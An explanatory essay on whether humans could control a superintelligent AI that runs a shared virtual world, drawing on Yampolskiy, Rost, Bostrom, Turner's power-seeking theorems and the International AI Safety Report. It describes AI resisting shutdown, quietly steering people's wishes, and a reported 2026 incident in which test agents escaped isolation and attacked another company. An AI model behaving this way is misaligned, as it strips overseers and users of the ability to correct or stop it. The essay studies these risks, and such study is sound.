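# Could humans control a superintelligent AI that runs a shared virtual world?

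## An AI that runs a world people share

Whether humans could control a superintelligent AI that runs a shared virtual world is a hypothetical question in AI safety and the philosophy of virtual reality. In this scenario, many people spend some or all of their lives in a computer-generated environment run by one AI far more capable than any of them. Controlling the AI means being able to direct, correct or stop it, even when it would choose otherwise.

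In *Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2022) defines a virtual world as an interactive, computer-generated space. He explained in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), that a film doesn't qualify because the viewer cannot act in it. World of Warcraft is a virtual world even though its players look at a flat screen. Virtual reality adds immersion, so the user sees and hears the space from within.

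Suppose two people meet on the quay of a harbour city in an immersive virtual world. They see the same boats, they talk, and one hands the other a key. The computers that run this world fill a building with an electricity supply, a cooling system and perhaps a few staff who can get inside. People with physical access to the hardware and power are the operators, and the people on the quay are inhabitants.

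A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and persuasion, so an AI that outdid every mathematician but couldn't persuade anyone would not qualify. Nobody had demonstrated a superintelligence by late 2026. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of work up to 31 August 2026, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe language models that already operate computers, delegate work to other AI agents and control robots and laboratory equipment. They found much better evidence that AI systems have gained new ways to act than that the systems reliably finish a job, recover from mistakes or stay within their authority. Because the review is about reliability, it doesn't estimate how far off a superintelligence might be.

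### Visitors, residents and uploaded people

How much the AI can do to the inhabitants depends a great deal on where their bodies are.

Visitors wear headsets but eat, sleep and hear the news in the physical world. When they take the headset off, the virtual harbour disappears. Immersion still affects them strongly while it lasts. Chalmers recalls being terrified as he stood on a virtual plank across a canyon, though he knew that an ordinary floor lay just below it.

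Residents live inside the world while machines tend their bodies. Chalmers expects people to enter some virtual worlds for work or pleasure and live in others indefinitely, and he compares the decision to move to one with emigration. He guesses that within a century virtual reality will be indistinguishable from nonvirtual reality, perhaps because brain-computer interfaces will bypass the eyes and ears. The body will still need food, drink and exercise, a problem raised in an interview with him that the Taipei Times reprinted. Someone or something has to provide these for residents and disconnect any who want to leave.

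The resident's situation resembles a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. A person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and has whatever experiences they chose beforehand. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 77 percent said they would refuse to enter Nozick's machine and 13 percent said they would accept. Chalmers thinks the comparison with virtual reality is misleading, because Nozick's machine plays a fixed programme to one person, whereas people in a shared virtual world make real choices and deal with one another. That difference matters here too, because an AI that only played back a script would have little to decide once the script was running.

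Uploading means reproducing the workings of a brain in a computer so that the person's mental life continues there. Nobody can do this, but uploaded people would exist only as software, on the same computers that run the world. When asked how he would upload himself, Chalmers chose to have his neurons replaced one at a time while he stayed conscious. He worries that copying him all at once and destroying the original would kill him. He believes that uploaded people could be conscious, but he wants some humans to stay biological in case he is wrong.

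This version looks the furthest from present technology. But Chalmers told the Future of Life Institute that a superintelligence would have little trouble with uploading. If he is right, the two could arrive close together. He also imagines simulated people, who are born in a virtual world and have lived only there. For questions of control, they are in the same position as uploaded people, with no body outside and no headset to remove. One world could hold all these kinds of people at once, and they might look exactly alike.

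### What running the world involves

Running a shared world involves five powers: setting its rules, generating what each person perceives, carrying their messages, recording what they do, and restoring earlier states. For example, for one inhabitant to hand another a key, the system must determine that the key exists and which door it opens, show it to both people, carry what they say to each other, and record who has it now. If something goes wrong, the system may have to put the key back.

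The rules determine what exists and what anyone can do, including whether a door marked "exit" leads out. Current designs implement the rules in different ways. The Decoder's *Web world models could give AI agents consistent environments to explore* reports that researchers at Princeton, UCLA and the University of Pennsylvania put them in ordinary program code and used a language model to write the descriptions and dialogue. The code checks every attempted action first, so the language model cannot let a player through a locked door. The company Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a looser approach, in which a user describes the physical rules in words and can later type that a room floods, and the model generates what follows. In the hypothetical case, the AI writes the rules and can rewrite them. The university design shows that an AI could have some of the powers involved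 in running a world without having the rest.

Generating perceptions is a separate job from keeping track of the world. The Decoder's *Agora-1 turns the N64 classic GoldenEye into a playable AI simulation* describes a system from the AI lab Odyssey that gives each job to a different model. One model calculates the shared state of the game, and a second turns that state into a different picture for each of up to four players, who never see the state itself. Odyssey's engineers work hard to make the pictures agree, but a system that draws each view separately could also deliberately show one person a boat and another empty water.

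The AI carries all speech, gestures and writing inside the world as data from one person's view to another's, including conversations about whether to trust the AI. It can record what inhabitants do with hardly any extra effort, because everything they do already passes through the computers that run the world.

Restoring a shared world to an earlier state is easiest to understand in a small system. *MultiGen* (2026) describes a world made up of a fixed map and a list of player positions, held in a common memory that every player's software reads and updates. If someone saves a copy of that memory and loads it an hour later, the world returns to its state at the time of the save. Restoring a city would be the same kind of operation but would need a far larger record. Visitors and residents would still remember the lost hour because their memories are in their heads, but uploaded people's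 memories are on the computers and could be restored to their earlier state along with the city.

In an ordinary online game, people hold the same five powers. Programmers write the rules and publish changes to them, the player's own machine draws the scenery by following fixed instructions, moderators read the chat logs, and an administrator restores a backup after a crash. These are often different people, who can overrule one another, and the server they maintain has no aims. In the hypothetical case, a single agent with its own aims does all of this work, possibly in ways that nobody else can understand.

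Halfway cases already exist, such as SpaceMolt, an online space game that AI agents play while people watch (PC Gamer, *This space MMO was coded by AI, is played by AI*, 2026). Its developer, Ian Langworth, had Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code write all 59,000 lines of code, and the Croatian magazine Bug's *AI agenti dobili su vlastiti svemirski MMO* reports that he had not looked at them. He said the game might contain features he did not know about. When someone reports a fault, he has Claude Code investigate it, then write and install a fix automatically. Langworth is still an operator in the full sense, and nobody's life depends on SpaceMolt. But he does not know all the rules of the world he owns, even though no superintelligence took that knowledge from him. He gave it up for convenience, in what he called a fun experiment.

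### AI-generated shared worlds in 2026

The closest systems to the hypothetical world are world models, neural networks that generate an interactive environment as people act in it. In 2026 they can do this for a handful of people at once, in settings borrowed from existing games. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) presents a model that learned the car-football game Rocket League from 10,000 hours of play by bots and generates four-player matches at 20 frames a second on one Nvidia B200 chip. In *WorldCast* (2026), each player of a simulated Counter-Strike 2 runs a local model instead of relying on a central generator. The models exchange only the state of the players and the scene, so the world can grow by adding machines. Keeping players' views consistent is still difficult, and *MultiWorldBench* (2026) proposes a test for it because earlier tests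 did not directly check whether one player's changes appear correctly to the others. Image quality has advanced further than sharing. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest world model in *Genie 4* on 27 October. It produces photorealistic scenes with sound, which users can alter by typing, and it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. Larger populations can share a world where AI edits a conventional game instead of generating every frame. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) tried one such massively multiplayer game, Spawn, and got its in-game agent to make him a castle and then a dragon, which he rode around the castle.

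Two minutes of consistent scenery is a long way from a city. The hypothetical case also needs an agent with goals, and Zhu and Cai point out that a world model can supply a convincing environment without containing one. Genie 4 already combines the two in a small way, since one of Google's Gemini language models plans steps and checks frames while the world model draws. *WorldCast* suggests that a shared world need not have one machine at its centre. The case therefore assumes that an AI holds all five powers, and people building such a world could decide against that.

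### Who runs virtual worlds

In *The Near and Far Out*, a 2022 interview with Epoché Magazine, Chalmers said the creators of a virtual world are "like the gods of that world", all-powerful and all-knowing about it. The interview took place inside Altspace, a social app that Microsoft owned, and his hosts complained that they could not remove a Windows logo behind them. Chalmers said Microsoft had access, at least in principle, to everything the three of them were doing, and could manipulate them through advertising and other kinds of bias. In the interview that the Taipei Times reprinted, he worried more broadly about corporations "controlling everything in our environments".

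The worry has extra force for Chalmers because he holds that virtual worlds are real. On his view, what happens in them really happens and people can lead meaningful lives there, so whoever owns such a world owns the place where people live those lives. Many philosophers reject that view, but they can still share the worry, since a person spied on or manipulated through an illusion is still spied on or manipulated. Chalmers makes a related point about the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humanity in a simulation without its knowledge. He objects to the domination and the ignorance rather than the simulation itself. He thinks it would be just as bad if the captors had moved everyone to a distant planet and wiped their memories.

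His preferred remedy is a "metaverse" (the collection of virtual worlds that companies were then promoting) that nobody owns, just as nobody owns the internet. He hopes users will own or control much of it. He also wants fairly strong rules on privacy and manipulation, but expects regulation to lag far behind the technology.

The gods in these interviews are companies, made up of people about as intelligent as their customers. Employees leak documents, courts can give orders, and regulators eventually intervene. If a superintelligence runs the world, it is much less clear that a change of owner would help. The users could own every computer it runs on and still depend on the AI for what they see and hear, and for what they believe about how it is behaving.

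Replacing the company with an AI connects two bodies of writing that have had little to do with each other. Writing on the control of superintelligence is usually set in the physical world. Writing on the philosophy of virtual worlds, in which *Reality+* is a central work, does discuss whoever runs the world, but mainly as a corporation or as the unknown simulators of our own universe. No published work appears to argue the combined case in full, though Roman Yampolskiy's separate simulated universes and Vladimir Slepnev's virtual utopia come near it.

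## What would count as human control

Human control has to hold even when the AI would choose otherwise. Suppose the AI that runs the harbour city lets nobody drown in its storms, settles quarrels fairly, and grants most of what people ask for. If it does this only because kindness happens to suit it, the inhabitants don't control it.

Writers on AI often conflate control with alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what people want or what is good for them. People could live happily under a perfectly aligned AI they couldn't stop, and they could control a badly misaligned one if they could reliably switch it off. The philosopher Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, treats control and alignment as related but separate problems. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, combines them. After collecting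 more than thirty published definitions, he asks how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He argues that nobody can fully achieve both safety and control.

Containment limits what an AI can affect or communicate with. Even if operators sealed off the city's computers so that the AI could not send any messages outside, it could still do as it liked with the people living in the city.

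Oversight comes closer to control, since it means watching and judging what an AI does while having the power to intervene. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) use the 2025 International AI Safety Report's definition of control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. In their model, an AI agent chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask, while a person chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The person can replace the agent's action or shut the agent down only if the agent asked. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would lead an agent to defer willingly. The rule would be too weak as a general account of control, because a person who saw the agent heading for disaster could do nothing unless it asked.

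Humans would count as controlling an AI if they had a power switch that it could not reach, or if it were disposed to accept correction without resisting, which AI researchers call corrigibility. A corrigible AI might think the inhabitants are foolish to keep an old bridge, but still leave it standing because they told it to.

### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining that someone in a self-driving car says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car takes her to the gym without being asked because it believes she would benefit from a workout.

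Suppose an inhabitant tells the AI to stop a storm. Under explicit control, the AI might stop it instantly, leaving the rain hanging motionless over the quay. Under implicit control, it might wait until the boats were in and then calm the wind. Under aligned control, it might infer that the inhabitant was worried about a friend at sea and bring the friend home. Under delegated control, the AI would decide the weather itself.

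These kinds of control describe how much an AI reads into an order, but not what happens when the passenger rejects its interpretation. She is in control if the car stops when she says "No, here, now", even if it had first set off for the rest stop, but not if it drives on because it knows better. She can even delegate the whole journey and stay in control, as long as she can take the decision back.

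Yampolskiy argues that none of the four kinds combines control with safety. An AI that obeys literally will carry out foolish and malicious orders, and an AI that uses its own judgement takes control away from people. He concludes that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both". He accepts that people could give up some capability and some control in return for a useful AI that posed limited risk. But he thinks limited risk is not good enough where extinction is possible, so he demands complete certainty that the AI is safe. Control in the ordinary sense doesn't require that certainty, since people say that a driver controls a car even though the brakes might fail.

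Yampolskiy also offers a paradox, modelled on "This sentence is false", to show that explicit control cannot be complete. Someone orders the AI, "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what it was ordered to do. Either way, he says, it violates the order and is therefore uncontrolled.

The logic of the "Disobey this order" paradox works, but it shows only that no agent can obey every possible order, not that people cannot control a superintelligence. Normally some responses would comply with an order, but none can comply with this one, since a response would comply only by not complying. An obedient army recruit couldn't carry it out either, but that wouldn't mean the recruit had escaped the sergeant's control. Yampolskiy correctly points out that the order differs from a merely impossible one, such as drawing a four-sided triangle, but the difference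 doesn't affect who controls the AI. An AI that replied "I can't make sense of that", and then stopped when someone told it to stop, would be under control.

In a footnote, he mentions a variant, "disobey my orders", that is more troubling if it refers to later orders. The AI can then comply without contradiction by ignoring everything the speaker says from tomorrow on. Complying would end her control at her own command, while refusing would mean she didn't have complete control today. A city could give up control the same way by voting to leave all further decisions to the AI.

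*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever anyone does. People in control must also be able to change their goals, so the city would lose control after its vote even if the AI delivered everything the voters had wanted that day.

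Chin and colleagues define human control as control over the things people care about, such as food and company, and they think people could keep it without controlling the AI systems around them. This is plausible in the physical world, where a farming village might get everything it wants while a superintelligence works on mathematics somewhere else. It is much less plausible in the virtual city, because everything an inhabitant could want there depends on the AI. Inhabitants who can't leave need some control over the AI to control their own lives.

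### Who would have to hold it

Chin and colleagues insist that any claim about control should specify who has it and at what level. "Humans" could mean each inhabitant, the inhabitants together, or the operators.

The inhabitants of a shared world cannot each direct it, because one will want a harbour wall where her neighbour does not. Yampolskiy makes the same point about any AI that takes orders from whoever is using it. Each person could still have a veto over what the AI does to her, and a way to leave. A visitor can leave as long as she can take off her headset, though the AI carries on as before. A resident may need someone to disconnect her. An uploaded person can leave only if somebody is willing to run her on other computers.

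Together, the inhabitants could do more, such as elect a council, vote on the harbour wall and order the AI to stop watching private conversations. But a group has control only if it can form a decision and get it carried out. The inhabitants depend on the AI even to form a decision, because it delivers their speeches and records their votes.

Operators have the most direct physical control over the AI because they have access to its power supply. This may not reassure the inhabitants, who could find themselves at the mercy of a company instead of an AI. The operators may therefore have control while the inhabitants have none. The minimum standard for human control is that some people can stop the AI. A more demanding standard is that the inhabitants can have it corrected, either directly or through operators who answer to them.

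Arvan argues that an AI with a human-like moral psychology might be conscious and have interests and a will of its own, in which case it would plausibly deserve rights. This leads to what he calls the New Control Problem, which is to ensure that humans and such AIs have a morally appropriate amount of control over each other. A superintelligence need not be like that, but if it were, complete human control over it might be wrong even if it were possible.

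### A kind ruler nobody can contest

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as non-domination. For Pettit, a person is unfree if anyone can interfere with her arbitrarily, whether or not they do. A slave with a gentle master is still unfree because he depends on the master staying gentle. Similarly, an AI that ruled the city kindly would still dominate the inhabitants if they had no effective way to contest what it did. Pettit thinks a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they have "equally shared control" over those who wield its power. By that standard, giving the operators a switch would not make the inhabitants free.

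Non-domination is one of six conditions Rost thinks any governing institution should meet. He applies them to an imaginary superintelligence with a limited constitutional role, such as monitoring compliance with treaties. Human institutions can override it, and it needs them to renew its mandate periodically. Rost assumes it at least tries to do its job.

| Condition | What it asks | Rost's finding for a superintelligence |
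|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow and accept the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, demand answers and impose sanctions? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
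| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels cannot handle? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Institutional resilience | Can everything else carry on if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |

Corrigibility is the condition closest to control as defined here, and the others mostly concern whether an arrangement is acceptable. Rost thinks institutional design might fix failures of subsidiarity and resilience because these are familiar kinds of problem. A single governing AI is a single point of failure, so designers could use several AIs that check one another. Legislatures will be tempted to give the AI another task each time it does one well, so independent reviewers could enforce the limits of its mandate.

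Legitimacy and non-domination are harder because the theories behind them assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. On the view that Rost takes from John Rawls, legitimacy requires reasons that citizens can assess. Better tools for looking inside an AI would help if its reasoning were merely hidden, but not if people could inspect every step and still not follow it. The usual remedy for domination is to reform the institution that dominates, but here the AI's power comes from the capability gap itself, which no institutional reform would close. Rost thinks a new theory, which nobody has worked out, might rely instead on structural constraints that prevent arbitrary interference however capable the AI is.

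He also argues that safeguards that normally back one another up would fail together. A central bank can keep its reasoning secret and still answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. The overseers of a superintelligent governor can't use any of these checks properly unless they can judge its performance for themselves.

Rost considers the objection that he has rigged the result by choosing standards that require people to understand an entity that, by definition, outthinks them. He replies that the six conditions give varied results for existing institutions, which is true but only partly answers the objection. He calls a capability gap "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the governor well enough for the usual mechanisms to work, so it follows almost immediately that those mechanisms fail. He has shown that even a well-meaning AI fails these tests if the gap is that wide,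 but not that superintelligence would open so wide a gap.

The virtual city is a harder case than Rost's. His governor has a limited mandate and works alongside human governments that have their own powers. The AI that runs the city writes the city's rules, so no lower level has independent powers unless the builders have divided up the work of running the world.

### Losing control with and without a struggle

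The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". According to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, some definitions cover failures that already happen, while others apply only to highly advanced AI.

In the 2026 edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues distinguish active from passive loss of control. In an active case, the AI undermines people's control, for instance by concealing what it does or resisting shutdown. In a passive case, people gradually lose control by relying too heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions. The same distinction appears in the 2025 edition, from which Overman and Bayati take two sources of passive loss: people trust an AI more than they should, or its decisions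 become too complex or numerous to check. The 2026 edition deals mainly with active loss. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also focuses on active loss, on the ground that a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

That is a reasonable priority for most AI systems, but in the virtual city passive loss of control could be just as hard to reverse. Suppose the AI cares for the residents' bodies so well that the nurses and engineers who once did the work retire, and nobody replaces them. If the operators then switch the AI off, the residents may die, even though the AI never resisted human control.

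Yampolskiy quotes a warning of this kind from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, who murdered three people to draw attention to his ideas. Kaczynski wrote that people might become so dependent on machines that "turning them off would amount to suicide". If the city were turned off, visitors would lose only an evening's entertainment, but uploaded people could die unless the operators kept a record from which to restart them.

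*Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes another definition, from the Institute for Security and Technology, under which operators have lost control when they can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to a previous safe state. In the city, the AI restores earlier states. To do so without it, the operators would need a saved copy that the AI could not alter and their own way to load it.

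### Three hard cases

On Chin and colleagues' definition, control includes deciding what to want, so people may have very little control over an AI that grants every request but also shapes what they request. Such an AI might make the public gardens a little more pleasant each year and the hall where people meet to discuss the AI a little draughtier, until nobody asks for a debate about how it runs the city. Anyone who counted orders given and orders obeyed would still conclude that the inhabitants had perfect control.

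Friends, architects and advertisers also shape what people want, and a person doesn't lose control of her life whenever a friend changes her mind. Control depends on whether the inhabitants could find out what the AI was doing and make it stop. To find out, they would need an independent channel, a source of information about the AI or its world that the AI cannot alter. The AI might mislead them without intending to. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but didn't make the answers correct more often.

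Suppose the operators have a working off switch but nobody would ever have reason to press it. If that is because the AI never does anything wrong, the operators still have limited control, since they can stop the AI even if they never need to. But they cannot use the switch to make the AI redesign the harbour, except by threatening to press it.

The case is different if the operators only think they have no reason to press the off switch. They may be watching a peaceful city on screens that the AI supplies. Rost says of override powers in general that having them formally is not enough if people can't use them in practice. An off switch therefore gives people control only if they can find out when to press it and can bear the consequences.

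The novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, presents the most difficult case. Its superintelligence, CelestAI, has instructions to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies", and it does this by uploading people into a virtual world of cartoon ponies. It needs each person's consent but may persuade them to give it.

This looks like real control for each individual, because CelestAI is trying to upload her and cannot until she says yes. But her veto covers only that decision, and once she has agreed, she lives on computers that CelestAI runs. Good arguments may have persuaded her, and she may be right to accept. But if CelestAI could have talked her into a terrible offer just as easily, the consent rule did nothing to protect her from one.

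The veto also doesn't give people any collective power. Someone who refuses can't stop her friends from going or correct what CelestAI does with them. CelestAI creates a social circle to suit each uploaded person. These companions are full people, but with this arrangement it's hard to see how the former humans would organise against CelestAI if they wanted to.

Iceman has since retracted the story as a forecast, arguing that language models learn human values from text and work nothing like CelestAI. If so, an AI with CelestAI's strange goal may be unlikely. The consent rule would still be a weak protection against any superintelligence that wanted people's agreement, because a superintelligence would, by definition, be far better than people at persuasion.

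## The argument from superior capability

The usual case for thinking that people couldn't control a superintelligence has nothing to do with virtual worlds. It rests on the difference in ability, and it has four premises:

1. The capability gap between the AI and the people meant to control it would be vast.
2. The AI would have goals that human control obstructs.
3. A vast gap would let the AI foresee and defeat whatever people did to stop it.
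4. Control has to hold every time, and a single failure may be permanent.

Therefore people could not keep control.

If premise 3 is true without exception, the AI defeats the safeguards on its first attempt, and premise 4 is unnecessary. Premise 4 is needed if the AI defeats them only occasionally, because it makes an eventual defeat nearly certain. Premise 2 is needed because an AI with no reason to resist would stop when told, however great its abilities. The argument therefore covers only active loss of control, not passive loss.

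The argument's four premises do not prove that control is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that "impossible" can mean ruled out by a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that." The premises support at most the second meaning. Attempts at a mathematical proof come from the theory of computation and mainly concern containment.

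### Where the premises come from

The first premise comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

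Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the main source for premise 2. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals will still pursue many of the same intermediate goals. He added to premise 3 that an AI too weak to win has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough. For most readers, the main support for premise 3 is Stuart Russell's comparison with gorillas in *Human Compatible* (2019). Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) states the premise more abstractly, describing control as an adversarial contest between people and something faster and more strategic than they are. One consequence, according to Clark's *Import AI 435* (2025), is that people who survived the arrival of such systems might still have disempowered themselves without meaning to.

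Yampolskiy supports premise 4. He thinks humanity may have several tries at the easier control problems but only one at the hardest, controlling a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use all four premises in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but argue mainly for the second and fourth. Developers train a modern AI instead of writing it line by line, so Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can choose its goals precisely. They also argue that people can't learn by trial and error from an AI that can kill them. They conclude that humanity would go extinct, which is a much stronger claim than loss of control and needs more support.

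### How wide the gap would be

Premise 1 looks true by definition here, since the AI is a superintelligence. But greater intelligence doesn't always lead to a better result. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses against a competent human would only draw. Weather in the physical world can't be predicted a month ahead because tiny measurement errors grow, and thinking harder doesn't remove them. If keeping an AI away from its power switch is like noughts and crosses, it hardly matters how much more intelligent the AI is than the humans.

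In some parts of control, greater ability may well stop helping just above the level of the best human, but it would be odd if this were true of persuasion, planning and finding software faults alike. People also have to secure every part of the arrangement, because the AI can choose where to compete and needs only one part where extra ability helps.

Another objection accepts the gap in capability but expects it to open slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades and gave people time to adjust. In slides of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, building products on it, and the slow process of people adopting those products and changing how they work. He stresses that models are far from being products. A language model can do very well in an evaluation without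 anyone having made something useful from it.

The blogger oliviahelens replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that even if AI's impacts arrive gradually, at least at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. She is right about the inference. A more specific problem is that slow adoption protects people only from systems that have to be adopted before they can do damage. Kahn (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still evaluating, and that no customer had adopted, hacked their way out of the test and attacked another company. Slow adoption wouldn't protect people in the virtual city either, because the AI would get its powers on the day the builders handed them over.

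Whether people can control AI systems depends on whether their means of control keep up with what the systems can do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write this gap as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time t and C_control(t) is people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They point out that there is no agreed way to measure either term. They also warn that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they currently need to be, and that a constant gap may have been unsafe all along.

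We can infer little about a vast gap in capability between humans and AI from the present one, because today's systems have not yet proved reliable, as Zhu and Cai's review found. But the July incident shows that an AI far short of superintelligence can escape a badly built enclosure.

### Why almost any goal favours staying switched on

Suppose the AI that runs the harbour city has only one goal, to have as many boats in the harbour as possible. If the operators cut the power, there will be no boats. If they change its goal to trees, there will be fewer boats. With more computers, it could run a bigger harbour. It therefore has reasons to stay on, keep its goal and acquire hardware, and it would have the same reasons if its original goal had been trees. Philosophers call maximising boats its final goal and the other three its instrumental goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is the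 claim that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental goals.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has long thought the worry confused. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people want to dominate one another because evolution made them that way, and that a machine has no such drive unless somebody builds it in. That seems true, and it would be a good reply to anyone who expected an AI to be ambitious or afraid of death. Russell answers that a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it is switched off, so a robot that can foresee this has a reason to prevent it, even without a survival instinct.

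Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle the dispute with mathematics. The simplest illustration comes from a follow-up, Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Pac-Man stands at a fork. If he goes left, a ghost will kill him, and if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and dying gets the 10 in only two of them. In the other four, Pac-Man does best by staying alive. If he could reach 99 things on the right, dying would be the best outcome in only one of every hundred arrangements.

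The theorem generalises this count. Turner and colleagues describe the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward attached to each state. Being switched off is a state that the agent can never leave. They measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

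V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already in s and can't influence that reward. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

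The rewards in any reward function can be shuffled among the states in different ways. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, and can end up somewhere other than the off state, at least as many shuffles favour ending up elsewhere as favour the off state. When the agent has more places to end up, a larger share of the shuffles favours those places over the off state, as with Pac-Man.

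This is a real result, but it rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent sees the complete state of a finite world and acts perfectly. It also counts every shuffle of the rewards equally, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random. They only conjecture that such agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense. Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement of perfect choice. Their result needs only a decision procedure that people can redirect towards different outcomes by changing its settings. They suspect that useful AI will increasingly be like this, since people want to give it many different jobs. They also note that the reward used in training need not become the trained agent's goal.

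Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks none of this comes close to supporting the conclusion people draw from it. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He therefore distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity. He finds good support only for the first.

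Thorstad also challenges the theorem by replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can move around counting sheep but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting shows that most ways of shuffling the agent's goals favour going there. Either most AIs would choose to go, in which case the danger has an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep and another. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but accepting it means giving up the counting argument. And since an agent acts on the goals it has, how it would have behaved with shuffled goals is relevant only if training could easily have given it those goals.

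In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis without that model. He assumes only that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it picks whatever gives the best outcome on average by its own standards. A surviving agent can do nothing, which gives it roughly the same prospect as its death would, and it usually has other options too. So survival rarely makes an agent worse off and often helps. Free information can't hurt it either, and money or computing power will normally give it more options.

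But Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. An agent that finds nearly every outcome acceptable wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants better odds of the few outcomes it likes. The two may therefore choose differently between the same two positions. His result is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power suits almost any agent. It is much less predictive when the agent has many rivals, because seeking power is then risky and rules out a quiet life. He leaves open whether aligning AI will be hard.

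Thorstad's objection is the best one to premise 2, but it is stronger against the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe than against the claim that humans will lose control of it. He is responding to an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that ends with the permanent disempowerment of humanity. An AI that leaves humanity alone and only stops people from switching it off has already escaped control, and it wouldn't need to want nearly as much power to do that. Premise 2 can still fail, because an AI might care about honouring people's decisions in the way that Thorstad cares about the law, but it would have to care about that more than about whatever a shutdown would interrupt.

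Thorstad thinks modern AI gives grounds for hope on this point. He asked the language model GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligence told only to cure cancer as fast as possible. He also asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, as Russell had imagined. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean, but weak evidence about what they will do when they are working on a task and nobody is asking them about ethics.

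In the July incident, OpenAI gave its agents hacking exercises, some of which mistakenly had no legitimate solution. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the exercise was scored. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the investigation, said in a podcast interview that the agents had also worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful.

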